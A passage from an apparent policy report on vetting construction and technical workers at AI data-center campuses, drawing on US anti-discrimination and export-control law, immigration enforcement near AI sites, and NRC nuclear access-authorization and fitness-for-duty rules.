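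Employers with four or more staff generally can't limit jobs to citizens. The law protects citizens, recent permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum from discrimination based on citizenship status. An employer may ask whether an applicant has the right to work and will need a visa sponsor, but an advertisement for "Only U.S. Citizens" could lead to a discrimination claim, according to the Justice Department's *Information for Employers About Citizenship Status Discrimination*. An employer may still choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, as Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* explains.

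Employers can generally require US citizenship only when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. J.E. Richards, which asked for US citizens at the QTS DH5 site, would need such a requirement to justify the request. A private owner's flow-down clause doesn't qualify, so an AI company that told its contractors to hire only citizens could expose every firm in the contracting chain to claims.

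Export-control law restricts who may receive certain technology, and companies often cite it, often wrongly, as a reason to exclude foreigners. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum have the same access as citizens, but other foreigners may need a government license. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers to check citizenship or immigration status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep that check separate from the I-9. An employer might need to check a technician who works with controlled server designs, but not a crew pouring concrete.

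### Arrests and allegations at AI sites

Public evidence of undocumented labour at AI megasites is thin. On 14 January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrested two dump-truck drivers bound for Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. The sheriff said the agents never entered the site.

Accounts differ on why ICE came. ICE said it was looking for one man, who had returned to the country illegally, and came across the second man during the operation, according to Richland Today's *ICE, RPSO carry out joint actions near Meta site* (2026). It denied targeting Meta. But an unnamed source said local police had asked ICE to come because of undocumented workers, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

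Three days later, sheriff's deputies stopped commercial trucks entering the construction area and handed 13 more people to ICE. None had a valid Louisiana driver's license. These 15 cases don't give a rate without the number of trucks stopped, and they are little evidence about the crews inside. A contractor's vetting is most likely to miss drivers, because they may work for a haulage firm and spend only an hour at a time on site.

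The only evidence of undocumented workers at Abilene comes from one electrician, who told Chow anonymously that they were on the site and were too scared to speak up. Crusoe replied that it "only hires employees authorized to work in the United States". Both statements could be true, because Crusoe hires very few of the people who build the campus and its reply does not cover subcontractors' crews.

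If the electrician is right, the fear he describes is itself a security problem. Yanik (2025) argues in *Immigration Protection as Labor Enforcement* that the threat of deportation keeps many immigrants from reporting abuse or helping investigators. A worker with that fear would probably also hesitate to tell a guard that a colleague had been photographing a network room. Anyone who learned of her status could also use it to blackmail her.

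### The raid on the Hyundai-LG plant

The clearest case of status checks stopping a megaproject comes from a battery factory. On 4 September 2025, federal agents raided the plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia, and arrested 475 workers, according to Construction Dive. Most were South Korean. The Migration Policy Institute reports that more than 300 soon left the country, although many of them had been there lawfully. Hyundai's chief executive expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months.

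Many of those arrested were specialists who had come to install equipment. Some had entered as business visitors, a status that can allow a foreign supplier's staff to install machinery it has sold but not to do ordinary building work. AI campuses also depend on engineers from turbine, chiller and server makers, some of them foreign companies. Visiting engineers usually stay on their home company's payroll, so a US contractor may have no I-9 for them. To avoid a similar raid, an owner would have to compare each visitor's visa with the work they actually do.

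Raids on this scale have been rare in commercial construction. Around the end of 2025, the chief economist of the Associated General Contractors told Construction Dive that he struggled to find a company that immigration policy had affected even indirectly, though other industry sources described workers who stopped turning up. The economist expected more enforcement at jobsites in 2026. In September 2026, ICE arrested at least 49 construction workers near a hospital project in Danville, Pennsylvania, many of them as they left for the day, according to immigration advocates cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

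Arrests outside the gate can clear a site of workers almost as effectively as a raid inside it, and leave the contractor rushing to hire replacements.

### Records held abroad

An engineer who moved from Manila two years ago has only two years of American addresses for a screening firm to search, so a clean report may cover just a small part of her adult life.

Private firms have no worldwide criminal database to search. Interpol's files are for police, and many countries release a criminal record only to the person it concerns or to a government body. European data protection law restricts what private companies may do with information about convictions. Some courts keep paper files, organized by district. An Arabic or Chinese name can have several English spellings, which makes records harder to match. A government that wants to place an agent abroad can also issue that agent a clean criminal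 record certificate.

Employers can partly make up for missing foreign records by asking the worker for a police certificate from each country where she has lived, or by paying an international screening firm to visit a court and telephone former employers. Both can take weeks. For a visiting engineer, the site may accept a letter from the manufacturer that sent her. Some employers treat a visa as proof of government vetting. Consular officers check applicants against watchlists, but the employer learns only that they issued the visa. Nuclear plants, which must confirm a foreign worker's immigration status, face the same shortage of foreign records.

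Government agencies can see more of a worker's past than employers can. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. But the article is about staff at AI companies, and agencies probably wouldn't search their files for thousands of pipefitters. When an employer can't check a worker's past, an escort is often the practical answer.

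### A campus built by migrants

In the Gulf, nearly all construction workers are foreign. In May 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Emirati company G42 and other partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Emirati citizens make up only about a tenth of the country's population, and building crews come mostly from South Asia, so a citizens-only rule would exclude almost all of the site's construction workers.

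For a project like this, a contractor in the Emirates usually starts recruitment by getting work permits from the labour ministry and asking a licensed agency in a country such as Nepal to find workers. The agency, which may rely on village brokers, checks workers' papers and trade skills, and earns money by filling jobs. Emirati law forbids charging workers for recruitment, but many workers pay anyway and arrive in debt.

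The host state ties a person to an identity much more firmly than E-Verify does. It screens the visa application, takes fingerprints for a national identity card and requires a medical test for infectious diseases. Since the early 2000s, border officers have also used iris scans to catch deported people who return under new names. The government has found it harder to check what people did in their home countries. In February 2018 it began requiring a certificate of good conduct for work visas, but suspended the rule within about two months.

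G42 does not appear to have published its own rules for vetting builders, and OpenAI can't easily judge the state's checks because the authorities have no general duty to explain to a foreign company why they approved someone. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. An American tenant would therefore depend partly on vetting by a government that might want to learn what is in the building. Workers' debts, and residence permits that depend on an employer, also give others leverage over them, and identity cards do not remove it.

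### Should nationality decide?

The main argument for nationality limits is that a foreign government can pressure its citizens by threatening relatives at home, withholding a passport or invoking the law. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires citizens to support state intelligence work. If an employer also can't search a worker's records, it has little basis for trusting them. A nationality rule is also quick and cheap to apply, and the rules for building classified facilities already restrict some work by citizenship.

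The US government may impose such limits suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off access for everyone outside the company and for its own foreign employees, Just Security reports. The department lifted the order on 30 June. A similar order covering a data center would give the owner a legal basis for excluding foreign technicians, but the owner might not know which technicians were foreign, since employers normally avoid collecting that information.

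The main objection to a citizenship rule is that citizenship is a poor predictor of loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow while working for the CIA and FBI, were both American-born. Their cases show how much a citizenship rule can miss, though they don't prove that foreigners are equally risky, because only citizens could hold those jobs. The rule would also clear a citizen with heavy debts and close business ties to a hostile state, while excluding a permanent resident who fled that state.

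Restricting a site to citizens could severely reduce the supply of labour. Immigrants, including naturalized citizens, make up 57% of drywall and ceiling installers, according to Peck (2026), in *Homebuilders say they struggle to find workers amid ICE crackdowns*. Strict rules may also make hiring less visible. Hahn (2025), a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center, told Congress that E-Verify drives workers off payrolls and into the informal economy. Her organization campaigns against expanding the program, and her argument concerns permission to work, not nationality. Still, a citizens-only rule would give labour brokers the same reason to supply foreign workers under citizens' names, and the owner would then know less about its crew than before.

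Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct. It cites US arms-export rules, which in some cases let companies screen foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business ties there. The closest scrutiny would go to the few people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards. Contacts and conduct seem a better test than nationality for permanent technicians, and an employer could ask citizens the same questions. This test is much harder to apply to construction workers. More than 600 people joined Project Jupiter in July 2026 alone, and one interviewer spending an hour with each would need almost four months.

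## How does a nuclear plant decide who may enter unescorted?

Nuclear power plants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A US reactor shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month, and the plant brings in roughly a thousand temporary workers to help the permanent staff with repairs. Most of them work for contractors, and many go on to another plant. One federal rule sets out the steps for deciding which of them may enter unescorted, a process called access authorization.

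The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) covers anyone seeking unescorted access to a plant's protected area, which is the fenced zone, or to its vital areas, the inner zones that hold equipment essential to safety. It also covers guards, the officials who decide on access, and people who could affect safety or security remotely by computer.

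A plant's program must provide "high assurance" that all these people are "trustworthy and reliable", so that they pose no unreasonable risk to public safety or national security. The rule specifically names radiological sabotage, an attack on the plant that could expose the public to radiation. Plants are expected to be cautious, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for "high" assurance.

The requirements built up over more than twenty years. Fingerprint checks began in 1987, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, issued the first version of 73.56 in May 1991. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC told plants to be more careful about access, according to its *Access Authorization Programs*. Orders in February 2002 and January 2003 required stricter controls. The NRC revised 73.56 in March 2009 to match those orders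 and gave plants a year to comply.

### From consent form to badge

An electrician who wants to work at a plant first signs a consent form, which lets the plant investigate her and share what it learns with other plants. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but the investigators still finish the checks they have started, and other plants can see that she withdrew. Otherwise she could avoid a bad result by withdrawing just before it arrived.

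She then discloses her personal history, including any earlier refusal of access. The plant can refuse her for giving a false answer, even if the true answer would not have justified refusal. Much of the investigation consists of comparing her account with records and with what other people say.

The plant must next confirm her identity. It has to establish that the Social Security number she gives is her own, which E-Verify cannot do. If she is a foreign national in the country temporarily, the plant must also confirm her immigration status. The NRC reminded plants of this duty in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026). When her fingerprint results arrive, the plant checks whether they match the identity she claimed. Fingerprints would probably expose a man using a citizen's name if the police had ever taken his prints under his real name, but otherwise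 they might not.

The employment check covers the applicant's last three years, or the time since her eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the last year, investigators contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, they contact only the employer she worked for longest in each calendar month. They ask why she left and whether the employer would rehire her, and they find out what she did while unemployed. If she says she was studying, they confirm that she enrolled and received grades. If an employer doesn't respond within three business days, investigators record this and must get confirmation from another source.

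Checking employment history is probably the most laborious step in vetting construction workers. An electrician who had six short jobs last year needs six inquiries, and some of the subcontractors may no longer exist. Microsoft's standard check on its suppliers' staff leaves out employment history. The nuclear check is also limited, because it covers only three years of what may be a long career and the rule requires only a "best effort".

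The plant next reviews a credit report, which can reveal misuse of a Social Security number and shows debts that might put the applicant under pressure. If she has lived abroad and lacks seven years of credit history in the United States, the plant must document its attempts to get information from the other country, though a record of unanswered requests could satisfy that requirement.

Investigators also ask references about her reputation. They can't use close relatives or anyone who lives in her household.

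### The FBI check

Federal law gives nuclear plants access to the FBI's fingerprint files, which most private employers don't have. The plant sends the electrician's fingerprints to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI and returns the results. The plant then considers her entire criminal record, with no seven-year limit. Workers who hold an active government security clearance don't need this check, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*.

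The rule on these checks, 10 CFR 73.57, limits how plants can use the results. A plant can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or dismissed charges, or solely because of an arrest more than a year old whose outcome the record doesn't show. Before any final refusal, the plant must let the electrician see her record and give her at least ten days to begin a challenge. If she disputes an entry, the plant must wait for the FBI to confirm or correct it before refusing her because of it.

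Plants also tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the government's terrorist watchlist, who has access. No commercial screening firm can offer a check against that list. But neither the watchlist nor the fingerprint files would normally reveal that an applicant was working for a foreign intelligence service.

### The psychological assessment and training

Everyone who applies for the first time must take a standardized psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets thresholds for each scale in advance. If the electrician's scores suggest a disturbance that could make her unreliable, a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews her. They also interview everyone who applies for the most critical jobs, such as reactor operator and armed guard, whatever their scores. If the assessment turns up a medical condition that could matter, the psychologist consults medical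 staff, and the plant's decision-maker receives the result with a recommendation.

The commercial checks that Microsoft and Amazon require include no equivalent of the psychological test used at nuclear plants. That test can flag signs of mental disturbance, but it isn't designed to identify a stable person with a hidden loyalty or a grudge.

The electrician must also complete training in behavioral observation, which means watching for signs that a person has become a risk. At a nuclear plant, co-workers share this duty with supervisors. She must pass an exam on what to look for before she gets access, and she repeats the training or the exam about once a year. If she reports a colleague, the concern must reach the official in charge of access, who reassesses him and must suspend or end his access if there is reason to doubt that he is trustworthy or reliable.

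During an outage, this arrangement makes the thousand new workers potential observers too. They are probably less useful in that role than permanent staff, since someone who arrived last week won't know whether a coworker is behaving unusually. But crews that travel together may know each other well.

Separately, she takes a drug and alcohol test.

### Who decides

A reviewing official makes the final decision on behalf of the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating license. The official can't approve the electrician until all the required information is in. The evidence as a whole must support the conclusion that she is trustworthy and reliable, so a clean record alone is not enough. The official can refuse her as soon as something disqualifying turns up, without waiting for the other results. The information can be used for this decision for only 30 days, so a plant can't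 complete the checks in June for an outage in October.

Contractors may do much of the investigating, but only the licensee can grant access. This avoids the conflict of interest in Amazon's system, where the vendor judges unclear results.

Anyone who collects information for the reviewing official must also pass a background check. The licensee's contracts must allow it to audit screening firms and their subcontractors at any time and without notice. This kind of flow-down clause is a condition of a nuclear plant's license, whereas data center owners have to negotiate it for themselves.

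### Refusal and appeal

If the plant refuses the electrician access or takes it away because of a concern about her, it must tell her the grounds and let her submit more information. She can then ask for an "impartial and independent" review by the company's own management. She has no access during the review, and since an outage may last only a month, she could win her appeal after the job has ended. Winning would still help her, because other plants can see the refusal.

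Another plant can't let her into its protected area, even with an escort, or let her work on its systems remotely, even under supervision, until she has passed the full initial process there.

This rule prevents a dangerous person from trying one plant after another, but it also means one official's mistake could shut an honest worker out of the whole industry for a time. One provision reduces that risk. If a plant suspends a worker's access only because a check is late, and the delay isn't her fault, the plant can't call the suspension a refusal. Once the completed check shows nothing bad, the plant must remove anything in her records that links her to the suspension.

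### Keeping access

Approval lasts only while the electrician meets several conditions. One is that she must promptly report any arrest, charge, conviction or other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. Parking and speeding tickets don't count. The reviewing official has to reconsider her access on the day the report arrives.

The nuclear rule works this quickly only if the worker is honest. If she says nothing, the plant may not find out until it next checks her criminal record, which could be almost five years later.

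A supervisor must review each worker once a year, and must also interview her if the two have not had enough contact for an informed opinion. The plant updates criminal and credit records at least every five years. For the most critical jobs it does so every three years, and repeats the psychological assessment every five. These jobs include:

- reactor operators and the staff who run plant equipment under their direction
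- armed guards and alarm station operators
- security managers and instructors who know how the plant would defend itself
- people who search for weapons and explosives
- administrators of the plant's computer networks
- people who can grant others access.

If the plant misses one of these deadlines, it must suspend the worker's access until it completes the overdue work. It must end her access if she spends more than 30 days in a row outside an approved program.

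The plant also keeps a list of the people who may enter each vital area unescorted, and the manager in charge of their work must reapprove it at least every 31 days. Only people who still need to enter for their jobs can stay on the list. A welder who has passed every check therefore loses access to a pump room soon after finishing the repair there. Under Microsoft's quarterly reviews, someone who no longer needed access could stay on a list for nearly three times as long.

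### What returning workers repeat

Plants share records because the full process would be very hard to repeat for a thousand people at every outage. When an applicant has signed a release, other plants must tell the plant considering her what they know about any time she was refused access or had it removed. Plants may also rely on each other's investigations and on what supervisors observed while the person had access elsewhere. If a plant or contractor learns something that casts doubt on a worker, it must correct the shared record. That same day, it must also tell the reviewing official at any plant where she has access.

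If a worker left her last plant on good terms, how much of the vetting she repeats depends on how long she has been away. She always has to give consent, update her personal history and confirm her identity.

| Time since last access | New employment check | New psychological assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | None | None |
| 31 to 365 days | Due within five business days after access resumes | None |
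| More than a year, less than three | Due before access resumes | Yes |
| Three years or more | Covers the last three years, due before access | Yes |

A pipefitter who has never worked at a nuclear plant might apply in February to join a spring outage in Illinois and go through the whole process. The job ends on 5 April, and on 25 April she applies to another company's plant in Georgia. Because she has been away for less than 30 days, the Georgia plant needs only her consent, her updated history and proof of her identity. It can also skip the fingerprinting if she asks the Illinois company in writing to transfer her file.

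She leaves Georgia on 30 May and spends the summer building a data center in Texas. On 20 September, after about 16 weeks away, she applies to a plant in Pennsylvania. That plant must find out what she did over the summer, but it can let her start work first and finish the employment check within five business days. It may take five more business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing in the past five years that might disqualify her. If the check is still unfinished after that, the plant must suspend her access.

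In the worst case, she could spend two weeks of a four-week outage inside the fence before anyone confirmed where she had been since May. The NRC accepts this risk for people a plant has recently investigated in full, but not for newcomers.

Suppose she then works only on data centers for two years. When she returns, the plant must check her employment since her last access before letting her in, and she must retake the psychological test. After three years away, she would have to start from the beginning.

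### How the system copes with an outage

The industry keeps its shared records in the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), a database run through its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. A plant hiring for an outage can look up when an applicant last had access and whether she left on good terms, then sort applicants by how much checking they need.

The United States has more than 90 reactors and around 50 or 60 refueling outages a year. If each outage used a thousand temporary workers, plants would make more than 50,000 temporary access decisions a year. The number of people would be much smaller, since many work several outages in a season. Most outages are in spring and autumn, when demand for electricity is low, so plants tend to need temporary workers at the same time.

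The savings depend on how many workers come back, and that share is hard to establish from outside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) notes that the industry's detailed manual on access authorization is not public because it contains security-related information. For example, if 700 of a plant's 1,000 outage workers had access somewhere in the past year, the plant would need new psychological assessments and completed employment checks for only the other 300 before they could start.

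Project Jupiter took in workers at a comparable rate in July 2026, and many data center electricians also travel between projects. A shared record could spare AI companies many repeated checks and would preserve what staff at one site had learned about a worker's conduct.

It would be difficult to set up, though. The first sites to join would have no earlier investigations to rely on, so they would have to vet nearly everyone in full. Nuclear plants can trust each other's work because they all follow the same rule and the NRC can inspect their records, whereas AI companies follow different standards. A private database of people whom sites had refused would probably also come under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and workers might reasonably see it as a blacklist. The nuclear system at least guarantees workers who are refused an explanation and an appeal.

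### Lighter checks at some newer plants

In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a new licensing framework for commercial reactors of many designs. Plants licensed under it can use a simpler access program, 10 CFR 73.120, if they meet a security test, which broadly requires that an attack could do only limited harm to people outside the site.

These plants don't have to give anyone a psychological assessment. Workers must still watch for worrying behavior and report it, but the rule doesn't require an exam or yearly refresher training, and supervisors may observe workers by video. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* requires the plant to update a worker's FBI record only every ten years. The plant keeps a current list of people with access, which managers don't have to reapprove every 31 days, and the reviewing official looks at access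 decisions once a year.

The simpler program is more demanding in other respects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises these plants to look back seven years for a first application, more than twice as far as 73.56 requires. It also recommends contacting at least two "developed" references, people the investigator finds rather than people the applicant suggests. An applicant can prepare friends for a call more easily than a former colleague she didn't expect anyone to contact.

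The NRC dropped the psychological test and the exam because a disloyal worker could do less damage at these plants. The same reasoning would support lighter checks for crews at an AI campus that has no servers yet, as long as the owner tightened the checks before valuable equipment arrived.

### The changes proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening the rule for existing plants as well. An executive order signed by President Trump in May 2025 had directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) contains the main proposed changes to access authorization.

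| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Criminal record update | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | Every 5 years, or 10 with government monitoring |
| Repeat credit check | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | None |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year, unless the supervisor sees the worker regularly |
| Vital-area list | Approved every 31 days | Approved every 31 days, or 6 months with government monitoring |
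| Audit of the plant's program | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |

The proposal would also remove the specific identity checks, such as validating a Social Security number, from the rule. Some of the methods would remain in NRC guidance, which plants don't have to follow. Existing types of plant could switch to the simpler 73.120 program if they showed that no attacker could carry out damaging sabotage there. The NRC also asked the public whether to keep the concept of vital areas.

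Public comments were due by 27 July. In late October, Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reported that the NRC had called a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations since Trump's order. This suggests that the security proposal was not yet final.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, chairman Ho K. Nieh defended the proposal by saying that existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency expects the whole package, which covers far more than vetting, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Nearly all of that would go to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized nuclear security, argues that the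 package's real purpose is to save reactor owners money. The group warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package would make plants more vulnerable to attack.

The commission told its staff in 2016 that it considers "high" and "reasonable" assurance equivalent, so the change from one to the other may matter less than it appears to. The practical changes matter more, and some are easier to defend than others.

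Government monitoring could well be an improvement. The NRC's main example is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps workers' fingerprints and automatically notifies an employer when one of its workers appears in new criminal records. A plant could then learn of an arrest that a worker hides long before the next five-year update. With the service, a plant might know more about its workers than it does now, even if it updated criminal records only every ten years.

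Dropping the repeat credit check is harder to judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says experience has shown that repeat checks add little, and that criminal updates and behavioral observation are better at finding problems. But falling deeply into debt is not a crime, so a criminal update would miss it, and a worker may hide her difficulties from colleagues. Her supervisor might also no longer have to write an annual review.

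Approving vital-area lists only twice a year has the weakest justification. A welder who finished his work in the pump room five months ago, and has no reason to go back, could still be on the list. Rap Back wouldn't catch this because it only reports trouble with the police.

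## What do nuclear fitness-for-duty rules add, and what applies during construction?

Access authorization is mainly a check of a worker's past. A second federal rule, 10 CFR Part 26, requires a fitness-for-duty program because nuclear plant operators also need to know whether a worker is fit to work today. The program consists of drug and alcohol tests, limits on working hours, and training in how to recognize impairment. It covers everyone with unescorted access to the protected area, including contractors' staff. A lighter version covers many of the people who build new plants.

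### Testing, step by step

An electrician hired for a refueling outage takes a drug and alcohol test before she gets access. Every plant must test for marijuana, cocaine, several opioids, amphetamines, PCP and alcohol, according to eCFR's *Fitness for Duty Programs*. Once she has started, she may not drink for at least five hours before a shift, and the plant can test her again:

- at random, without notice
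- for cause, when someone sees signs of substance abuse or the plant receives credible information about it
- after an event, if her mistake may have contributed to a serious injury, a radiation release or a significant loss of safety
- as follow-up, to confirm that she has stayed off drugs or alcohol after an earlier problem.

Each year, a plant must carry out at least half as many random tests as it has people in the program. It tests every week, including some nights, weekends and holidays, and it can pick someone again the day after a test. At the minimum rate, a plant would test about 39% of its permanent staff at least once a year. An outage worker who stays four weeks has less than a 4% chance of a random test, so the pre-access test matters most for short-term workers.

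A certified laboratory analyzes the sample and runs a second test if the first is positive or the sample looks diluted or substituted. A medical review officer, a physician trained in drug testing, then checks for a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription, before the plant treats the result as a violation. Plants check the laboratories by sending them disguised samples with known contents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that these checks reveal poor work every year, including samples containing drugs that a laboratory had reported as drug-free.

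Drug test results can take more than a week. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who gave a random sample on 17 July 2025 and was on duty at the reactor two days later. The laboratory reported on 28 July that the sample was positive for cocaine. He tested positive again when he tried to regain access two months later.

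At existing plants, a worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive test and at least five years after a second. Under the sanctions in the eCFR, anyone who uses illegal drugs or drinks alcohol inside the protected area loses access for at least five years the first time. Cheating on a test or refusing to take one leads to a permanent ban.

The people who run the tests must pass background, credit, criminal and psychological checks. They can't assess a relative or a colleague from their own work group.

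### What the tests find

Moltzen, citing NRC slides, reports that 1,174 workers at US nuclear plants failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years, and that plants caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. Cheating usually accounts for 25% to 30% of drug-testing violations, so the 1,174 probably includes the 293. Most people who cheat submit a sample that isn't their own, such as synthetic urine.

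Calculating a failure rate from these counts requires the number of tests. According to the NRC, plants ran about 149,000 tests in 1997. In 2012, the programs that reported electronically ran about 158,000, of which 0.64% were positive. If plants ran around 150,000 tests in 2025, roughly 0.8% led to a violation. In the general US workforce, 4.4% of urine tests were positive in 2024, according to EHS Today's *Fentanyl Positivity Is 7 Times Higher in Random Tests vs. Pre-Employment Screening* (2025). Nuclear workers seem to fail much less often, perhaps because people who expect to fail don't apply, though the two groups don't take identical tests.

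Contractors' workers test positive two to three times as often as plants' own employees, both before access and at random. A detailed breakdown by type of test is available from the NRC for 1997:

| Type of test | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 84,320 | 1,096 | 1.30% |
| Random | 60,829 | 172 | 0.28% |
| For cause | 722 | 149 | 20.64% |
| Follow-up | 3,296 | 31 | 0.94% |

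The figures are old, but the pattern is still useful. Tests before access produced three-quarters of the positives. For-cause tests caught nearly as many people as random tests with about one-eightieth as many samples, which suggests that a supervisor's suspicion is a good guide to whom to test. Random tests can still catch people nobody suspects, as happened at Watts Bar, and may deter others.

The security package that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would halve the random testing rate, to 25%, for most plant employees. Contractors, reactor operators, guards and some supervisors would stay at 50%. The change would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year. At the 1997 positive rate, those tests would find about 35 people, and probably fewer, since employees fail less often than contractors. That estimate leaves out people who stay sober only because they might be tested, whose number is unknown.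 New York State objected that the NRC had not properly analyzed the effects, and the IBEW also criticized the changes.

### Limits on working hours

Part 26 also limits some workers to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. They must also have a 34-hour break in any nine-day period, according to the NRC.

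The work-hour limits apply to reactor operators, guards, some emergency staff, and people who maintain equipment important to safety. Most engineers are exempt because colleagues check their calculations before anyone relies on them, while a tired operator's mistake can take effect immediately.

An electrician working 60 hours a week at Abilene would usually be within these limits. The limits exist mainly for safety, but they also help security, since a guard at the end of a double shift may miss an intruder on a camera.

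### Before the fuel arrives

A nuclear plant must have its full vetting process for workers, called access authorization, in place "before fuel is allowed on site (protected area)", according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule requires FBI checks, references and psychological tests for unescorted access. A new reactor can take ten years or more to build, and the rule does not apply for most of that time.

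Until then, subpart K of the fitness-for-duty rule applies to anyone who builds, or directs the building of, structures and equipment that matter to safety or security. An electrician wiring an emergency pump and a crew pouring the reactor's foundation need to be in the program, but a crew putting up an ordinary office block does not.

These workers take a drug and alcohol test before they start, and again for cause or after certain accidents. Random tests are optional, but an owner that decides against them must train monitors to watch the crews for signs of drug use or impairment, and decide how many monitors the work requires. A worker accused of a violation can get an impartial review of the facts.

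eCFR's *FFD Program for Construction* also requires the owner to have reasonable assurance that the builders are "trustworthy and reliable, as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse". Subpart K does not require a criminal record check, an employment history, references or a credit report. Microsoft's standard supplier check covers more of an electrician's past than Subpart K requires for someone wiring safety equipment in a new reactor.

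Subpart K is a minimum, and owners can add a commercial background check. Under separate rules, people who see Safeguards Information, the protected details of a plant's security, generally need an FBI fingerprint check whether or not fuel has arrived.

The rule is stricter for guards, quality inspectors and construction supervisors. They must take random tests, and the owner has to look into their employment history.

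| | Builder under subpart K | Guard, inspector or supervisor during construction | Worker with unescorted access at an operating plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before starting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random tests | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Employment history | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| FBI record check | Not required for this work | Not required for most of these jobs | Yes |
| Psychological assessment | Not required | Not required for most of these jobs | Yes |
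| Limits on hours | No | Generally no | Some jobs |

Plants licensed under the new Part 53 framework must have a fitness-for-duty program for construction workers from the start of construction. But a draft NRC guide from 2024 set the deadline for the plants' simpler access program at just before workers first load fuel into the reactor.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

The best American example is the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where Southern Nuclear and its partners added two reactors beside two already running. More than 9,000 people worked on the site at peak. Southern ran two fitness-for-duty programs, one under subpart K for most workers building safety equipment and a stricter one for guards, inspectors and supervisors.

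In June 2019 the NRC let Southern use some short-term workers without enrolling them even in the lighter program, as long as they had an escort and stayed no more than 30 days in any 60. According to NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (2019), Southern's reasons were that the program was costly and that quick access to workers for urgent jobs could bring the reactors online sooner.

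The escorts were in the fitness-for-duty program themselves. Southern trained them to watch for unsafe or strange behavior, stop work if they saw a problem, and call security. An escort can keep a visiting welder out of the wrong room, but would find it much harder to tell whether a specialist has done something subtly wrong to equipment the escort doesn't understand. At a site with as much turnover as Project Jupiter, a 30-day exception might cover a large part of the crew.

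The first fuel for Vogtle 3 reached the site in December 2020, but its arrival did not trigger full access authorization. Southern kept the fuel in a controlled access area under separate security rules and asked the NRC to postpone full authorization until just before loading fuel into each reactor. The NRC agreed in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (2021). It reasoned that fresh fuel is low in enrichment and poses little danger, and that the risk of sabotage increases only when workers put the fuel where a reaction can start.

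A month later, another NRC exemption (2021) did the same for the full fitness-for-duty program. Without it, Southern would have had to collect employment histories and personal disclosures from its remaining builders and start managing their hours. The NRC judged the cost unjustified, partly because much of the work left was minor, such as paving roads and moving trailers.

By the time workers loaded fuel into Vogtle 3 in October 2022, fresh fuel had been on the site for nearly two years. The exemptions expired separately for each reactor. Vogtle 4 did not get its fuel until August 2023, so for about ten months the full rules applied to Vogtle 3 while construction rules still applied to Vogtle 4.

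The NRC's June 2026 proposal would extend parts of this arrangement to other sites. Those sites would need the full fitness-for-duty program in place before fuel is loaded, rather than before it arrives, and owners could escort construction workers instead of enrolling them.

The best-known problem at Vogtle 3 was faulty work. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that crews had not properly separated safety-related electrical cables from others, so a single fire or fault could have disabled backup equipment. Southern had to redo a large amount of wiring. Nobody suggested sabotage, but a great deal of bad work had passed the first rounds of inspection on one of the most closely supervised construction projects in the country.

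### Hinkley Point C

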